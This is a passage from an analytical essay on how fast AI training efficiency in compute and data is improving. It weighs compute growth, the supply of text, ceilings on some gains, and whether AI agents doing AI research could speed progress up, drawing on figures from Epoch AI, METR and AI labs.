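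People have drawn different conclusions from this gap. Byrnes thinks much better algorithms are waiting to be found, and guesses that one consumer gaming processor would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Both believe that current methods lack something fundamental, but they need other evidence to say how soon someone will find it.

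One commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that a new method could spread quickly once it exists, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central to training every leading model during 2025. That is evidence of how fast companies adopt a working method, but researchers may take much longer to discover one.

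## Whether the measured rates will continue

Small differences between the published rates compound into very large ones after a few years. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match Grok 4 after five years of progress at each rate.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Gain over five years | Compute to match Grok 4 |
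|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, core learning methods only | about 4× | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.57× | Recipes and datasets swapped in small models | 9.5× | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 243× | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues, benchmark scores | about 7,800× | 6.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 100,000× | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

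If training efficiency improves 1.3× a year, matching Grok 4 would still take more than a quarter of its original compute. At 6× a year, it would take about 8% of the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B in 2025. The rates also cover different things, so choosing one partly means deciding what counts as progress.

Projections for data also vary widely. The recipe-swapping experiment suggested that six years of better recipes cut the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.9. Five more years at that pace would cut them by a further factor of 1.7. One reading of the fixed-text experiments suggests that the need for data halves every 15 months, which would cut it by a factor of 16 over five years.

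### Slower growth in compute

If the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers are right, much of the measured gain came from inventions whose advantage grows with compute. Efficiency would then improve more slowly whenever compute grew more slowly. In the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows about 1.8-fold a year when training compute grows fivefold a year, and 1.4-fold when it grows 2.5-fold. If compute stopped growing, only the gains that don't depend on scale would remain. These came to 2.6× over eleven years, or 9% a year, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take 26 years.

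That is the pessimistic extreme, because the calculation leaves out post-training and better data. Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives a rough idea of how much they might matter. Using an earlier version of the same experiments, he puts the yearly gain at 2.23×, most of it from scaling up two known inventions. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is about a third of his best guess of 10× a year, but nearly three-quarters of the older estimate of 3×. Ho warns that these numbers can't be compared cleanly. Still, if progress has been as fast as 10× a year, most of it must have had other causes, and those might continue even if compute growth slows.

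Such a slowdown is likely within a few years, though it may not have reached the leading companies yet. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the rest of the industry because it and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the AI compute in operation.

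Companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and data centres. You estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

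Growth across the wider industry has already slowed from its peak. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Large sites also take longer to build. According to Epoch AI, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but very large centres typically take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion cluster is likely to take four or five. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

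Slower growth wouldn't stop progress. You points out that companies can keep adding chips without raising their spending, that chips will improve, and that researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. A company with a fixed budget would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

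To test this, someone could train a model every year with the best available recipe and the same compute, say 10²² FLOP. The link between efficiency and growing compute would be weak if scores kept rising as fast as before, and strong if they levelled off while the largest models kept improving. Ho observed that capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, which is some evidence that the link is weak, at least when progress includes better data.

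This argument is mainly about savings in compute, but it also applies to savings in data. Bigger models, ensembles and repeated passes all reduce the amount of training text needed by using more compute, so developers short of compute would find them harder to use.

### Gains with a ceiling

Some improvements can't go on for long because they are close to a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, engineers can at most double their speed. Faster kernels, like the engineering gains in the dispute over Amodei's figure of 4× a year, lower the cost of training but not the number of operations.

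A limit on one part of a system can also hold back the whole. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of what it was, a gain of 1.8×. Even if the process needed no compute at all, the gain would be only 2×. Progress can therefore be fast for a short time and then stall until someone finds a way to improve the other process. Similarly, progress on Atari agents nearly stopped in 2016 until researchers found a new idea.

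Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may improve much further. Whether the measured rates continue therefore depends on which kinds supply the gains. If developers published their yearly savings by source, a growing share from faster kernels and better use of chips would suggest that the rate will fall. Similar gains year after year from new update rules or network designs would suggest that it won't. These ceilings apply to compute and cost, but the known ways of reducing the text needed for training also have limits, as the experiments on a fixed amount of text showed.

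### The supply of text

Developers following Chinchilla's recipe increase text in proportion to the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the text they need doubles each year, while web text grows by only about 3%. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that language models will train on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train small models on more text than the recipe suggests, as many now do to make their models cheaper to run.

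The range is when datasets can no longer grow by adding public human text, though models may keep improving after that. Villalobos and colleagues list three ways to continue: generating synthetic text, transferring what models learn in data-rich fields, and using data more efficiently. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), synthetic text still isn't replacing real text in pretraining, but careful data selection is giving good results. The report's example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and performs about as well on several benchmarks. This difference is in parameters, so it doesn't show an equal reduction in training compute or text.

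A shortage of text could slow the savings in compute, because better datasets seem to have produced many of them. If *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* is right, further savings depend largely on how much better training data can get. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost. Once a developer has thrown away the worst nine-tenths of the web, doing the same to the remainder would leave very little to train on.

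They are more hopeful about data for post-training, such as automatically marked practice problems. Suppliers can produce more of these if developers pay for them, and AI systems may be able to build some. Developers are still learning how to make good ones, so there may be plenty of room for improvement. The gains would be largest in areas like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

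*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also mentions an argument that data won't become a bottleneck, because most past progress came from using data more efficiently. It cites Ho and colleagues' study of pretraining, but this is weak support because the study couldn't reliably separate savings in data from savings in parameters.

Developers could show whether text is becoming a constraint by publishing how many different tokens they train on and how often they repeat them. If the number of different tokens stopped growing while the compute needed for a given score kept falling, that would show efficiency can improve without more text. If both levelled off at about the same time, Villalobos and colleagues' warning would look much more serious.

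### A new reason to save data

The scarcity of text also gives companies a reason to work on sample efficiency. While there was more text to collect, collecting another trillion tokens usually cost less than developing a method that didn't need them.

A determined effort could bring quick gains, as it did when researchers retuned Atari agents and when Kim and colleagues revived old techniques, but neither case shows that the gains would continue. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given score might even rise if companies turn to ensembles and repeated text. Measurements of compute efficiency could then show slower progress while models were learning more from the same amount of text.

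Some new companies are aiming for much larger efficiency gains. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported in early 2026 that Flapping Airplanes had raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. The company wants to build systems that learn more like people, who it estimates are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. Its ideas include new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the standard training method.

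Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Its goal is a model that needs 100 times less data and keeps learning from experience after its initial training. Tworek said he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there. He thinks current designs can still improve but have limits.

Investors consider the problem worth funding, but funding and targets aren't evidence that anyone can solve it. At a halving every 15 months, a 100-fold saving would take more than eight years. To reach it sooner, Core Automation would need either much faster improvement or one very large discovery.

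The company could take an independent test like NanoGPT Slowrun without revealing its method. But Slowrun trains models on 100 million tokens and its reference curve ends at 1.8 billion, so it can't yet measure a saving of more than 18×. To show a 100-fold saving, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have to match a well-tuned ordinary model trained on 10 billion. The company would also have to start from an untrained network, since a pretrained one would already have learned from other text.

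### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which could make progress faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot between 2023 and 2025, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on Anthropic's figures, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent.

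Other measurements point in the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared decisions people and Claude made during AI research, and judged Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

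Most of these numbers measure activity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Epoch AI looked for harder work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. That suggests AI is helping with substantial work, though the work is still software engineering rather than finding better ways to train models.

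METR found that Anthropic's capability scores are growing nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. This is the best evidence that AI assistance affects AI progress itself, but nobody has published the corresponding change in compute or data savings.

#### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI assistance can speed up a company's research without making progress accelerate indefinitely. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress amplifies itself only if the help from better AI systems outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

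Cunningham and colleagues try to put numbers on it. They ask whether better algorithms would produce AI systems that speed up research enough to make the growth rate itself keep rising, with no increase in staff or compute. In their model, this happens if

(growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The growth rates are logarithmic, and capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the slope of capability against the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The first term is 1 on the assumption that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Each extra point of capability would therefore have to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

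One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies in early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%, which is below the threshold.

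The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, and even the top of that range would give only about 4% per point. But the effect of each additional point seems to be growing, so an average over the whole period may be lower than the current figure.

The threshold also depends on which rate of progress is used. If efficiency grew sixfold a year and the other two values stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 9.4%, only slightly above the estimate. At 10× a year it would be about 7%, which is below the estimate. These figures overstate the difference, because Ho, Denain and colleagues got their faster rate by assuming that extra compute does less for capability, which would lower the 6.5 and raise the threshold again. Even so, the conclusion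 depends on which rate is chosen, and the rates are very uncertain. Faster growth in research effort, such as OpenAI's 100-fold increase, would also raise the threshold if progress didn't speed up to match.

In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho leans against such an acceleration, but in his essay for Epoch AI he still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency in a single year.

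Even a real acceleration might be limited to certain tasks. AI agents do best where a program can quickly check the result, such as speeding up training code, and less well where success is hard to define. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of the six lead its capability index. The compute needed to reach a given benchmark score could therefore start to fall much faster than the compute needed for ordinary professional work.

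#### When more researchers don't help

Automation could add huge numbers of AI researchers, but they will speed up progress only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one.

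Some steps also have to wait for others. Researchers may need the result of one training run before they can design the next. Adding chips lets them run more experiments at once, but doesn't make a sequence of experiments much shorter. Standard models of automated research don't account for this, because in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

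Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly methods for coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly, an explosive acceleration may take longer or not happen at all. Without one, automation could still raise the yearly gain from, say, 3× to 6×, but the gain would then stay at that level.

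AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code and records instantly and new copies need no training. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to speed up NanoGPT training, to find the number at which adding more agents stops helping and to see whether better coordination tools raise it.

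A related METR experiment has already found limits for single agents. It compared how much agents and human contributors could speed up NanoGPT training for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues report that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. If newer agents can spend ten times as much before their progress stalls, that would be good evidence that automated research can keep up the rate of compute savings. Repeating the test with a fixed amount of text, as in Slowrun, would show whether it can also keep up the rate of data savings.

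#### Experiments as a bottleneck

Testing new ideas also takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models and the rest went into experiments. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the number of experiments it can run will limit progress.

Small experiments are cheap, but they can mislead. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other innovations look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been useless with GPT-2, so a laboratory limited to models of that size might have rejected one of the most valuable recent ideas. Research on training with less data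 has the same problem, because the published experiments use far less text than commercial models do.

It isn't clear how far better researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of experiments. One study estimated this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but its results were inconclusive. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued in a newsletter listed by Epoch AI that the debate over automated research rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

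Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams different, randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Using AI agents in place of people would make this cheaper. If teams with ten times as many agents but the same compute found savings much faster, automation could raise the rate even while the supply of chips grew slowly. If they were hardly any faster, the rate would depend mainly on compute, and the slowdown in new computing capacity would matter much more.
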